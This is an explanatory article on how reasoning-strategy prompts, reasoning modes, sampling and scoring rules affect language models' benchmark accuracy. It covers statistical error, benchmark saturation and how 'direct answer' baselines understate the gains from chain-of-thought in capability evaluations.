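# How the reasoning strategy in a prompt changes a language model's benchmark accuracy, and what this means for capability evaluations

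## What is a reasoning strategy prompt, and what goes into a benchmark score?

A benchmark for a language model is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and the model's accuracy is the share it answers correctly. The evaluator puts each question in a prompt, which may also include an instruction about how to reason, such as to answer immediately or to check the work first. An instruction like this, which doesn't change the question, is called a strategy prompt. A default prompt contains only the question and the required answer format. The same model can score differently under different strategy prompts, which matters when a benchmark score is used to measure the model's capability.

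### One question under four instructions

*Group Pattern Selection Optimization* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a short example with four versions of one prompt. The model must convert the point (0, 3) from rectangular to polar coordinates, which give a point's distance from the origin and its angle. The answer is (3, π/2), because the point lies three units straight up from the origin, a quarter turn from the horizontal axis. Every version asks for the answer in a box, so that a program can find it, and only the words after that request differ.

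| Strategy | Instruction after the question |
|---|---|
| Default prompt | None |
| Direct answering | "Provide the final answer concisely. Do not self-reflect or self-criticize." |
| Reflection and verification | "Reflect on your reasoning and verify correctness before the final answer." Then, as a separate sentence: "If you find errors, correct them and then provide the final answer." |
| Multi-solution exploration | "Explore multiple solutions, then provide the final answer based on them." |

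A language model writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. An instruction to verify makes the model more likely to write out a check, here perhaps by converting (3, π/2) back to confirm that it gives (0, 3). The final answer then depends partly on that check. An instruction to explore might lead the model to try the textbook formula for the angle, the arctangent of y/x, find that it divides by zero at this point, and use a sketch instead. The instruction doesn't change the model's weights, and the model may not follow it. Even so, Wang and colleagues measured a 13-point gap between the best and worst of the three instructions for one small model on competition mathematics.

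The word "direct" has two main meanings in the literature, and Wang and colleagues use both. When they sorted existing responses by strategy, they counted a solution as direct if it went step by step without reflection or verification. But their direct instruction asks for a concise final answer. A solution with six lines of algebra and no checking fits the first meaning but doesn't fit the second well. *A comparison of chain-of-thought reasoning strategies across datasets and models* (Hebenstreit et al., 2024) uses "direct" in a third way, for a prompt with the question and answer choices but no instruction, which is the same as the default prompt. A "direct" score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the model could write out its working.

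Strategy prompts go back to 2022, when Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting. A chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes out before its answer, and Wei and colleagues elicited it by placing worked examples before the question. In the same year, Kojima and colleagues replaced the examples with one sentence, "Let's think step by step." Zhou and colleagues then found a longer variant by automated search. In early 2023, Hebenstreit et al. compared nine such prompts with no instruction on six models. GPT-4 did better with all nine, while for Google's Flan-T5 no instruction was still among the best options. Developers have since trained what are called reasoning models, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long reasoning before they answer, whether or not the prompt asks for it.

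### What a score belongs to

A score belongs to a whole combination of choices, of which the model is one. Accuracy on a given benchmark can be written as a function:

A(m, s, r, t, n, g)

Here *m* is the model with its weights fixed and *s* is the strategy prompt. The reasoning mode, *r*, is a built-in setting that turns long reasoning on or off or sets its length. The sampling settings, *t*, are mainly the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, and the maximum length of a response. The evaluator draws *n* responses to each question, and the scoring rule *g* turns them into a mark. The effect of a strategy prompt *s*, compared with the default prompt *s₀*, is then

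A(m, s, r, t, n, g) − A(m, s₀, r, t, n, g)

with everything except the strategy prompt the same on both sides. If anything else moves as well, the difference is no longer a measure of the prompt.

Published scores often fail this condition. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the open-weight model GLM 5.2 at 91.2%. Vals AI, a company that tests models, lists the same model at 85.6% on its *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard. The gap is as large as many effects that researchers attribute to prompts, and we can't tell from the two scores alone which ingredient produced it.

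Some routine parts of a benchmark's setup, such as the limit on response length and the method of extracting answers, favour one reasoning strategy over another. Wang and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens per response on the AIME, a mathematics competition, but half that on GPQA. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) counts a response that reaches the length limit as wrong, so a strategy that makes responses longer can lose marks because the model runs out of tokens. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, takes the last answer that its program finds in a multiple-choice response, to allow for self-correction. A program that took the first answer would penalize reflection, because it would grade the answer that the model later corrected.

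An evaluator's standard prompt is not always a default prompt in the sense used above, because it may already include a mild reasoning strategy. Artificial Analysis's GPQA prompt gives only the question, the options and the answer format, but its AIME prompt asks the model to solve the problem "step by step". Vals AI asks for step-by-step reasoning on both benchmarks.

### Instructions, modes, samples and tools

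Strategy prompts and reasoning modes are two of four ways to improve a model's performance that people often confuse. A strategy prompt is text, and it works only to the extent that the model follows it. A reasoning mode is a setting that the developer provides, and its effect can be much larger. On Vals AI's *AIME* leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95.4% with its thinking mode on and 76.9% with it off, under the same prompt template.

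Sampling many responses is different from multi-solution exploration. In exploration, the model tries several approaches within one response, can refer to its earlier attempts as it writes, and chooses among them. In sampling, the model generates each response separately from the same prompt, and a rule outside the model combines the results. Ten samples under a direct instruction may use about the same amount of compute as one response that explores ten approaches, but only the single response tests how well the model can compare its own attempts.

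Tools change the task even more. Agent software lets a model run code or look things up over many turns. Handshake AI, which made VIALS, a benchmark of questions about scientific images, asks for a single response without tools, while Artificial Analysis runs the same 161 tasks with code execution and up to 100 turns. A score from one set-up is weak evidence about a prompt effect in the other.

All of these are part of elicitation, which is everything an evaluator does to get a trained model to show what it can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) says that such evaluations are concerned with what AI systems can and cannot do. A benchmark run only records what a model did under one combination of settings. If the model succeeds, it is fairly safe to conclude that it can do the task, provided that guessing and memorized answers do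 not explain the success. If it fails, it is much less safe to conclude that it cannot, because another prompt might have brought out a correct answer from the same weights. Testing a model in a way that yields a lower score than it could reach is called under-elicitation.

### How responses become a number

Pass@1 is the probability that a single response is correct. Evaluators usually estimate it by drawing several responses per question and averaging; Wang and colleagues drew four. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* responses is correct. If a model answers a question correctly with probability *p*, and its responses are independent, then

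pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that answers a question correctly 30% of the time has a pass@1 of 0.30 and a pass@10 of 0.97 on that question, so mixing the two measures can easily mislead readers. *Principled Thoughts for Latent Recursive LLM Systems* (2026), for instance, gives pass@10 for the AIME and pass@1 for every other benchmark. Pass@k also depends on someone picking out the correct response, which during a test means using the answer key.

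Majority voting, also called self-consistency, doesn't need an answer key. The evaluator samples several responses and takes the most common final answer. The effect on accuracy depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose again that the model is right 30% of the time. If its wrong answers are widely scattered, the correct one will usually win the vote. If half of all its responses give the same wrong answer, voting lowers accuracy, and taking more samples makes the wrong result more certain.

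Every score also carries statistical error, because a benchmark is a finite sample of the questions that its makers might have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged evaluators to treat their results with the ordinary tools of statistics. The basic one is the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the score over an unlimited supply of similar questions. For accuracy *A* on *N* questions, with one response to each, it is

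SE = √(A(1 − A) / N)

At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 9.1 percentage points for the 30 questions of one year's AIME, 3.6 for GPQA Diamond and 2.2 for a 500-question test. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so a single pass through one AIME is hardly enough to distinguish a model at 50% from one at 60%.

Repeated runs remove only part of the uncertainty in a score. Vals AI ran each model eight times on the AIME papers of 2024 and 2025, which makes 480 responses to 60 questions. If all 480 were independent, the standard error at 50% accuracy would be 2.3 points. But repeats average out only the chance in the model's responses, not the luck in the choice of questions. If the model always solves half of the 60 questions and never solves the rest, the repeats add no information and the standard error is 6.5 points. Real cases fall between these two.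 Comparisons between two prompts are more precise than comparisons with an outside standard, because both prompts are tested on the same questions and much of the luck in the choice of questions cancels.

### The benchmarks and how much room they leave

Most of the evidence on strategy prompts comes from five benchmarks. The description of GSM8K below is based on *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026), and the GPQA sizes come from *SOD* (2026), a paper on small agent models.

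| Benchmark | Content | Questions | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | About 8,500, of which evaluators use the test portion | A number |
| MATH-500 | Competition problems in seven subjects | 500, a random sample from the larger MATH set | A number or expression |
| AIME | US competition for strong high-school students | 30 a year, in two papers of 15 | An integer from 0 to 999 |
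| GPQA | Graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry | 448 in the main set, 198 in the Diamond subset | One of four options |
| MMLU-Pro | Graduate-level questions in 14 subject areas | About 12,000 | One of ten options |

The answer format determines the score a model would get by guessing blindly, which is 25% on GPQA, 10% on MMLU-Pro and almost nothing on the AIME. GPQA's Diamond subset keeps the questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Evaluators often quote human scores of 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts on Diamond, but those figures probably describe the wider pool of questions, because experts should score far above 65% on questions selected this way.

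By the end of 2026, the strongest models score close to the maximum on these tests. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest observed score. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks they studied. On AIME 2026, the *Beam Model Technical Report* lists three open-weight models between 97.1% and 99.2%. On GPQA Diamond, the top score in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* is 96.3%, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the test from its main index in September because it considered the test saturated, having already removed MATH-500 in August 2025 and MMLU-Pro in January 2026. Even Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, reached 96.0% on MATH-500 in tests by Wang and colleagues, and GSM8K is easier still.

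Because these benchmarks are saturated, they can barely measure whether a strategy prompt helps the strongest models. A model at 97% on the AIME can gain at most three points, which is less than one question is worth in a single year's exam. A harmful prompt can lower the score by much more, so the older tests can still detect harm. Measuring gains requires weaker models or harder questions.

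## How much does accuracy change when only the strategy prompt changes?

The most direct evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who ran four reasoning models on the same questions under each of the four prompts shown earlier. The instruction to answer concisely without reflecting lowered the score in every comparison, by as much as 11.6 percentage points. No instruction beat the default prompt by more than 3.4 points, and gains of that size could easily be due to chance.

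### How models reason without an instruction

Wang and colleagues first looked at which strategies models use when the prompt doesn't ask for one. They sampled 1,000 reasoning traces (written chains of thought) from seven models, including DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. About 98% of the traces fell into three categories: direct solution, reflection and verification, and exploration of multiple solutions. Reflection and verification was the usual strategy, particularly on science questions. The remaining traces used analogy or backward reasoning.

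These shares are approximate. The labelling prompt calls for the single most appropriate strategy, but a long trace can contain a direct derivation, a check and a second approach. The prompt also lists only four labels, including "others", while the published results use five categories. Wang and colleagues don't report comparing the labels with human judgments.

Between 84% and 90% of two small models' default responses on the AIME were classified as reflection and verification, and nearly all the rest as exploration. An instruction to reflect is therefore mostly redundant for these models, while following an instruction not to reflect would require them to change their usual strategy.

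### Scores under the four prompts

The main results cover Nvidia's Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which has 7 billion and was trained on reasoning generated by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The scores below are percentages from before Wang and colleagues trained both models to choose strategies for themselves.

| Model | Prompt | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
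|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 1.5B | Default | 53.3 | 33.3 | 92.1 | 40.5 |
| | Reflection and verification | 47.5 | 30.8 | 92.2 | 41.3 |
| | Multi-solution exploration | 55.0 | 34.2 | 91.7 | 38.6 |
| | Direct answering | 41.7 | 27.5 | 90.1 | 39.3 |
| DeepSeek 7B | Default | 48.3 | 33.3 | 93.2 | 47.6 |
| | Reflection and verification | 50.0 | 33.3 | 92.6 | 47.6 |
| | Multi-solution exploration | 48.3 | 36.7 | 90.3 | 47.5 |
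| | Direct answering | 43.3 | 26.7 | 88.1 | 44.8 |

Compared with the default, the direct-answer prompt lowered Nemotron's accuracy by 11.6 points and DeepSeek's by 5.0 on AIME 2024, but lowered their accuracy on GPQA by only 1.2 and 2.8 points. The largest gain over the default was DeepSeek's 3.4 points with the exploration prompt on AIME 2025, or four more correct responses out of 120. Most of the 13-point gap between Nemotron's best and worst prompts on AIME 2024 comes from the drop with the direct-answer prompt, since the exploration prompt scored only 1.7 points above the default.

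Neither of the other two instructions is reliably better than no instruction. Nemotron's accuracy on AIME 2024 was 5.8 points lower with the reflection instruction, although the model already reflected in 87.5% of its default responses there. Such a large drop would be surprising if the instruction only encouraged what the model already did. It may be chance, or the wording may have changed something other than the strategy.

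Wang and colleagues also tested the full-size DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode on:

| Model | Prompt | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Default | 86.7 | 83.3 | 82.3 |
| | Reflection and verification | 90.0 | 83.3 | 80.8 |
| | Multi-solution exploration | 90.0 | 80.0 | 82.8 |
| | Direct answering | 83.3 | 76.7 | 76.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Default | 76.7 | 67.5 | 58.0 |
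| | Reflection and verification | 75.8 | 70.0 | 57.6 |
| | Multi-solution exploration | 80.0 | 68.3 | 58.5 |
| | Direct answering | 74.2 | 64.2 | 55.4 |

Direct answering again gives the lowest score in every column, and the largest gain over the default is 3.3 points. For DeepSeek-R1-0528, that gain is probably just one more correct answer. All of this model's AIME scores are multiples of 1/30 and its GPQA scores are multiples of 1/198, which suggests that it answered each question once, although the paper's stated rule is four responses per question on all benchmarks.

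### Which differences are larger than chance?

Wang and colleagues publish no error bars, but it is possible to estimate them. Four responses to each of 30 AIME questions make 120 responses. If these were independent, the standard error of a score near 50% would be

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 120) ≈ 4.6 points

If two such scores were independent, their difference would have a standard error √2 times as large, or 6.5 points. Even Nemotron's 11.6-point loss would then be only 1.8 standard errors, slightly short of the usual threshold of about two. Wang and colleagues tested both prompts on the same questions, so the actual standard error is smaller.

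*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) gives a better estimate, based on ten runs of the same DeepSeek 7B model. The standard deviation between runs was 6.3 points on AIME 2024 and 5.9 on AIME 2025. Averaging four responses per question halves these figures, so the difference between two prompts has a standard error of about 4.5 points on AIME 2024 and 4.2 on AIME 2025. If Nemotron varies about as much as DeepSeek, its 11.6-point loss is 2.6 standard errors and probably real. DeepSeek's own 5.0-point loss on AIME 2024 is only 1.1 standard errors, and its 3.4-point gain from exploration on AIME 2025 is only 0.8.

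Accuracy can rise by 3 or 4 points without any change to the prompt. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B scored 42.9%, 43.8% and 47.5% on AIME 2024 in three runs that differed only in the random seed, the number that initializes random sampling. Each score averages eight responses per question, twice as many as Wang and colleagues used.

Choosing the best instruction after seeing the results also inflates the apparent gain. If reflection and exploration had no effect on AIME accuracy, the better of their two noisy scores would still beat the default by an average of 0.56 standard errors of a single score, or about 1.7 points. In the main table, the better of the two beats the default by an average of 1.9 points across the four AIME comparisons, which is close to what chance alone would produce.

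The changes on MATH-500 are smaller but measured much more precisely, because 500 questions with four responses each give 2,000 responses. The standard error of a difference is at most about 0.9 points. DeepSeek's losses of 5.1 points under the direct prompt and 2.9 points under the exploration prompt are both far larger than the standard error. Nemotron's 2.0-point loss under the direct prompt is borderline, especially since the main table contains 24 comparisons with the default and about one of them should pass a two-standard-error test by chance. On GPQA, the standard error of a difference is about 2.5 points if the questions are the 198 in the Diamond subset, so chance could explain either small model's loss.

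The loss of accuracy under exploration may come from the limit on response length, which was half as high on MATH-500 as on the AIME. Wang and colleagues don't report response lengths, so this explanation is untested.

The best evidence that direct answering lowers accuracy is that it scored below the default in all 14 combinations of model and benchmark in the two tables, by an average of 4.6 points. If the instruction had no effect, each difference would be about equally likely to go either way, and the chance of 14 losses would be 1 in 16,384. Reflection raised the score in five of the 14 cases, lowered it in six and left it unchanged in three. Exploration raised it in eight, lowered it in five and left it unchanged in one. The experiment therefore gives much stronger evidence that direct answering lowers accuracy than that reflection or exploration raises it.

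### Weaknesses in the data

Nemotron's default score on AIME 2025 is 33.3% in the paper's comparison of strategies but 35.8% in two of its other tables. With 35.8% as the baseline, exploration's 0.9-point gain would become a 1.6-point loss, and the loss from direct answering would grow from 5.8 points to 8.3.

A more serious problem affects the results after training. For the trained Nemotron model, the three rows of fixed-strategy scores match three rows from a different experiment, in which Wang and colleagues removed parts of their training method one at a time. All nine scores on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA are identical to the last digit:

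| Fixed strategy, after training | Part removed from training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | Trying several strategies | 49.2 | 33.3 | 40.5 |
| Reflection and verification | Selecting the best strategy | 53.3 | 35.8 | 40.0 |
| Multi-solution exploration | Masking the instruction | 56.7 | 33.3 | 40.3 |

A coincidence on this scale is implausible. Most likely, someone copied the numbers into the wrong table, and it isn't clear which table is right. The scores from before training don't have this problem, but an error like this is a reason to replicate them too.

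Wang and colleagues' untrained scores for DeepSeek 7B also look low next to those of other laboratories. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, drew 64 responses per question from the same model and measured 54.4% on AIME 2024 and 40.0% on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 52.3% and 39.0%. Wang and colleagues' default scores were 48.3% and 33.3%, and even their best AIME 2025 result with a strategy prompt, 36.7%, is below what both other groups got with ordinary mathematics prompts. The comparison isn't exact, because Zhu and colleagues' prompt included "Let's think step by step", but scores differed more between laboratories here than between the default prompt and any strategy prompt that helped. If whatever caused the gap between laboratories shifted the scores for all four of Wang and colleagues' prompts equally, the differences between those prompts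 would be unaffected, but it may not have.

Wang and colleagues also didn't report how often the models followed the instructions. They had a method for labelling strategies, but published its results only for responses to the default prompt. The scores therefore measure the effect of telling a model to use a strategy, which may be smaller than the effect of using it. Because each strategy has only one wording, the experiment can't separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the strategy. The direct prompt is especially hard to interpret because either the request for a concise answer or the ban on reflection could have caused the drop in accuracy.

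### Different kinds of reasoning on logic puzzles

Zhang, Wisniewski and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models*, did check whether models followed their instructions. They used four strategies modelled on how people solve logic problems:

- Supposition following: assume something, trace the consequences and try an alternative if they lead to a contradiction.
- Chain construction: link the statements into a sequence that leads to the conclusion.
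- Compound strategy: combine several statements to reach intermediate conclusions, then combine those.
- Concatenation: merge statements into one that carries all their implications.

Each prompt defined its strategy and listed the steps. TruthQuest has 2,400 puzzles in which the model must work out who is lying and who is telling the truth. ZebraLogic has 1,000 puzzles in which the model must work out from clues who lives in which house and, for example, which pet they own. The researchers tested Microsoft's Phi-4-14B on both sets, DeepSeek 7B on TruthQuest and Qwen3-8B on ZebraLogic.

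No strategy consistently improved accuracy. Compared with a prompt that named no strategy, accuracy fell in 13 of 16 comparisons, rose in two and did not change in one. The changes ranged from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 1.8. With samples of this size, none of the individual changes is clearly distinguishable from chance.

The models followed the instructions at least some of the time. The researchers read 100 TruthQuest responses per prompt and recorded which strategies each response used. The table gives the share of responses that used each strategy without and with the instruction, and the change in accuracy in percentage points.

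| Strategy | Phi-4: share using it | Phi-4: accuracy | DeepSeek 7B: share using it | DeepSeek 7B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposition following | 88% → 99% | −2.1 | 64% → 81% | −0.7 |
| Chain construction | 12% → 61% | +1.8 | 11% → 53% | −0.9 |
| Compound strategy | 12% → 81% | −0.1 | 34% → 78% | −2.0 |
| Concatenation | 17% → 55% | +0.2 | 2% → 32% | −0.4 |

These figures allow a rough correction for incomplete compliance. Suppose that an instruction affects accuracy only by changing the strategy. If it raises the share of responses that use the strategy from *f₀* to *f₁*, and the strategy changes accuracy by *d* in the responses that switch, then the measured effect is

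(f₁ − f₀) × d

For chain construction on Phi-4, the measured effect is 1.8 points and the share rises by 0.49, so *d* is about 3.7 points. For the compound strategy, the share rises by 0.69 and accuracy hardly changes. Imperfect compliance can therefore make an effect look smaller, but it doesn't explain why most of these effects are so small.

Together with Wang and colleagues' results, this suggests that whether a prompt discourages reasoning matters more than which kind of reasoning it requests. The comparison between the two studies is indirect, because Zhang and colleagues' puzzles differ from mathematics and science questions, and all of their prompts let the models reason in writing, so they didn't test a direct-answer prompt.

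An average change near zero can also result from larger effects that cancel out. On the easier ZebraLogic puzzles, Phi-4 scored 58.6% with no named strategy and 65.3% with chain construction. On the harder ones, chain construction lowered its score from 15.1% to 9.4%. All four strategies raised Phi-4's accuracy on the easier puzzles and lowered it on the harder ones, but Qwen3-8B didn't show the same pattern.

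Syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion, provide similar evidence. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), 14 models judged 160 syllogisms at three temperatures, and the four prompting strategies had no significant overall effect. Adding worked examples to the question lowered mean accuracy by 3.6 points, but answers went from right to wrong in 786 cases and from wrong to right in 546, together about 20% of the 6,720 cases. Some of these answers would probably have changed even if the researchers had repeated the same prompt.

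### Tests on stronger models

No one seems to have fully replicated Wang and colleagues' experiment on stronger models. The closest experiment is in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), where Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested four leading models of early 2026 on 80 problems from the AIME and the AMC, the easier contests that lead up to it. Each model answered each problem twice, once when prompted for a single solution and once when prompted for multiple distinct strategies.

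| Model | Single solution | Multiple strategies | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 77 of 80 | 78 of 80 | +1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79 of 80 | 77 of 80 | −2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76 of 80 | 69 of 80 | −8.8 |

The scores left almost no room for gains, but Claude did worse with the multiple-strategy prompt. It solved eight problems only with the single-solution prompt and one only with the multiple-strategy prompt. If the prompt made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. This is modest evidence, because Yang and colleagues ran the same test on four models, which made it more likely that at least one would show such a split by chance. The loss is harder to dismiss because a response to the multiple-strategy prompt counted as correct if any one of its solutions had the right answer.

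Yang and colleagues asked the model for a list of separate solutions in a fixed format. This differs somewhat from the multi-solution prompt that Wang and colleagues tested, which asked the model to explore and then settle on one answer. Yang and colleagues also didn't test reflection or direct answering.

A smaller comparison suggests that a prompt can stop helping as models improve. According to the survey of earlier work in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026), Khan found in 2025 that constrained chain-of-thought prompting helped GPT-4o but not GPT-5, which did better with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. Khan used one prompt per strategy, so the result could depend on the wording.

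## What does a direct-answer prompt measure?

Researchers usually measure the benefit of written reasoning by subtracting a model's accuracy when it answers directly from its accuracy with a chain-of-thought prompt. The result is right only if the direct answers contain no reasoning. Many models reason even when the prompt forbids it, so their direct score already includes part of the benefit and the measured gain is too small. This may also have reduced the measured losses from direct answering in *Group Pattern Selection Optimization*.

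### Models that reason when told not to

*How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?* (2023) compared two prompts for ChatGPT. Accuracy was 74% when the prompt said only "Calculate:" and 66% when it asked for a step-by-step solution. ChatGPT already wrote out its steps for long expressions without being asked, so the step-by-step prompt added little.

Telling a model not to reason works only partly. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, with their reasoning modes off or at the lowest setting. One prompt added the instruction "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning." With that prompt, a judge model found visible steps of inference in 0.1% of responses to yes/no questions, 5% for multiple-choice questions and 62% for open-ended mathematics questions, compared with 99.7% for open-ended questions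 without the instruction. The instruction also lowered accuracy on the mathematics questions by about 15 points.

The answer format affects how often models reason, even when the questions are the same. Lei and colleagues rewrote a set of mathematics questions in three formats and gave them to Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode off. The model reasoned visibly in 37% of responses when it only had to check a proposed answer, 87% when it chose among options and 90% when it had to produce the answer. A direct-answer prompt therefore probably prevents reasoning more effectively on GPQA, which is multiple-choice, than on the AIME or MATH-500.

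Turning off a reasoning mode doesn't guarantee a direct answer either. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested three Qwen3 models with the mode off on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond, and a judge model found written reasoning in 92% to 100% of the responses. The paper's example prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning, so the models may have been following instructions. A score labelled "non-thinking" can therefore depend heavily on written reasoning.

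Training results have a similar problem. Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, studied models trained further in their non-reasoning mode. They reversed a shift in the models' internal activations and traced 42% to 79% of the accuracy gains to reasoning that the original models could already do in their reasoning mode.

### Requested and forced answers

The most detailed study of how this affects measured gains is *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, which Ariel, Hadad and colleagues published in November 2026. They compared two ways of getting a direct answer:

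- **Requested answer:** the prompt asks for only the final answer, without any working, but nothing stops the model from writing more.
- **Forced answer:** the evaluator writes the beginning of the answer into the model's response, and the model can add at most 16 tokens, or a few words.

Forcing a model to answer directly requires both beginning its answer for it and tightly limiting its tokens. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, limited Qwen3-8B to 16 tokens on GSM8K without beginning its answer. Every response hit the limit, and the model scored 1.4%. The same model scored 25.9% in Ariel and colleagues' tests, which began the answer for it. Beginning the answer without a tight limit leaves room for reasoning. When Lei and colleagues tried this with four models, some responses contained reasoning inside the answer box or continued after it. Even so, average accuracy on open-ended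 questions, scored on the first boxed answer only, fell from 83.8% to 32.8%.

Ariel and colleagues tested 29 open-weight models of up to 35 billion parameters, with any reasoning mode switched off. Each model gave requested answers, forced answers and chain-of-thought answers on three benchmarks: GSM8K, the 398 MATH-500 problems with numeric answers, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and language tasks. One of the 29 didn't qualify for BIG-Bench Hard. They held back a fourth benchmark, HotpotQA, until they had finished their other analyses. Its questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. They ran every condition with 24 randomly drawn prompt templates to average out the effects of wording and layout.

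A requested answer counted as long if it exceeded 16 tokens, the limit for most forced answers. The share of long answers, *w*, averaged 43% on both GSM8K and MATH-500, and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, it ranged from 0% for some models to 100% for others.

An answer's length is only a rough sign of reasoning. A judge model found a step toward the answer in 63% of long answers on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard. Most of the other long answers only added text, such as a restatement of the question. At most 1% of short answers contained such a step, so *w* is close to an upper limit on how often a model reasons.

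Accuracy depended strongly on length. On MATH-500, long requested answers were correct 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers and 46.9% for chain-of-thought from the same models on the same questions. Long requested answers therefore gained 20 of the 29 percentage points that chain-of-thought gained over forced answers. Short requested answers were correct 24.3% of the time, fairly close to the 27.9% for forced answers to the same questions.

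### How the baseline changes which model gains more

Models differ widely in how often they reason when asked for a direct answer. If the rates were equal, the gains would shrink but the order of the models might stay much the same. GSM8K results for two of the six larger models that Ariel and colleagues tested separately illustrate the effect of unequal rates. The gains are in percentage points and come from unrounded scores.

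| | Llama-3.1-70B | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Requested answers that were long | 41% | 0.3% |
| Accuracy, forced answers | 34.5% | 56.2% |
| Accuracy, requested answers | 56.4% | 56.5% |
| Accuracy, chain-of-thought | 95.1% | 96.8% |
| Gain over requested answers | 38.8 | 40.4 |
| Gain over forced answers | 60.6 | 40.6 |

Llama and Mistral appear equally good at answering directly, and appear to gain about equally from chain-of-thought, when the prompt only requests a direct answer. When the models are forced to answer directly, their accuracy differs by 22 points, and Llama gains 20 points more than Mistral from reasoning. Llama scored high on the requested answers because it often wrote out its working.

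Among the 29 smaller models, replacing requested answers with forced ones changed which of two models gained more in 18% of pairs on BIG-Bench Hard, 20% on GSM8K and 21% on MATH-500. Changing only the template reversed 4% to 8% of pairs. Many of the reversals from forcing answers were not near-ties. On MATH-500, the two models' gains differed by more than 5 points with both requested and forced answers in 314 pairs, and 50 of those pairs still changed order.

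Requested answers also depend on how the request is worded. Ariel and colleagues wrote four versions of the sentence asking for the final answer. Switching versions changed the order of 13% of GSM8K pairs when they measured gains against requested answers, but only 1% when they measured gains against forced answers. In every model whose rate of long answers varied substantially between versions, accuracy rose with that rate.

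They also tried a prompt with no instruction about working, which is close to a default prompt. Almost every GSM8K answer was then long, and 49.8% of pairs changed order between requested and forced answers. When the prompt banned showing any working, a third of answers were still long and 16.3% of pairs changed order. Comparing chain-of-thought with a default prompt therefore shows whether adding the instruction helps, but gives very little information about how much the model depends on written reasoning.

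### Correcting for reasoning in the direct answer

The share of long answers makes it possible to estimate one gain from the other. Let *C* be a model's accuracy with chain-of-thought, *F* its accuracy with forced answers and *R* its accuracy with requested answers. Suppose that long requested answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought answers and short ones are as accurate as forced answers. Then

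R = wC + (1 − w)F

and subtracting both sides from *C* gives

C − R = (1 − w)(C − F)

The expected gain over requested answers is the gain over forced answers multiplied by the share of requested answers that were short.

Ariel and colleagues applied this formula to Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's commercial flagship, with its reasoning mode off. On MATH-500, the model gained 16.0 points from chain-of-thought over its forced answers, and 79% of its requested answers were long. The predicted gain over requested answers is

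(1 − 0.79) × 16.0 ≈ 3.4 points

The measured gain was 2.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 3.9. The model was already reasoning in most of its supposedly direct answers. The judge read 80 of the model's long mathematics answers and found a reasoning step in all of them. The small gain therefore doesn't show that the model hardly needs written reasoning.

The correction also worked fairly well for the panel of 29 models. On MATH-500, 84 of the 406 pairs of models were in a different order when ranked by gains over forced answers than when ranked by gains over requested answers. The correction reduced this to 24 pairs, and on GSM8K it reduced the number from 83 to 48.

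These errors can mislead a company that uses the gains to allocate computing power. Ariel and colleagues considered a team that has enough computing power to use chain-of-thought with only a third of its models and will ask the rest for short answers. On MATH-500, choosing that third by gains over forced answers lost 13.2 points per chosen model compared with the best possible choice, while choosing by corrected gains lost only 0.8. The correction takes little work, because counting long answers requires no answer key and 50 questions were enough for a good estimate of *w* in mathematics.

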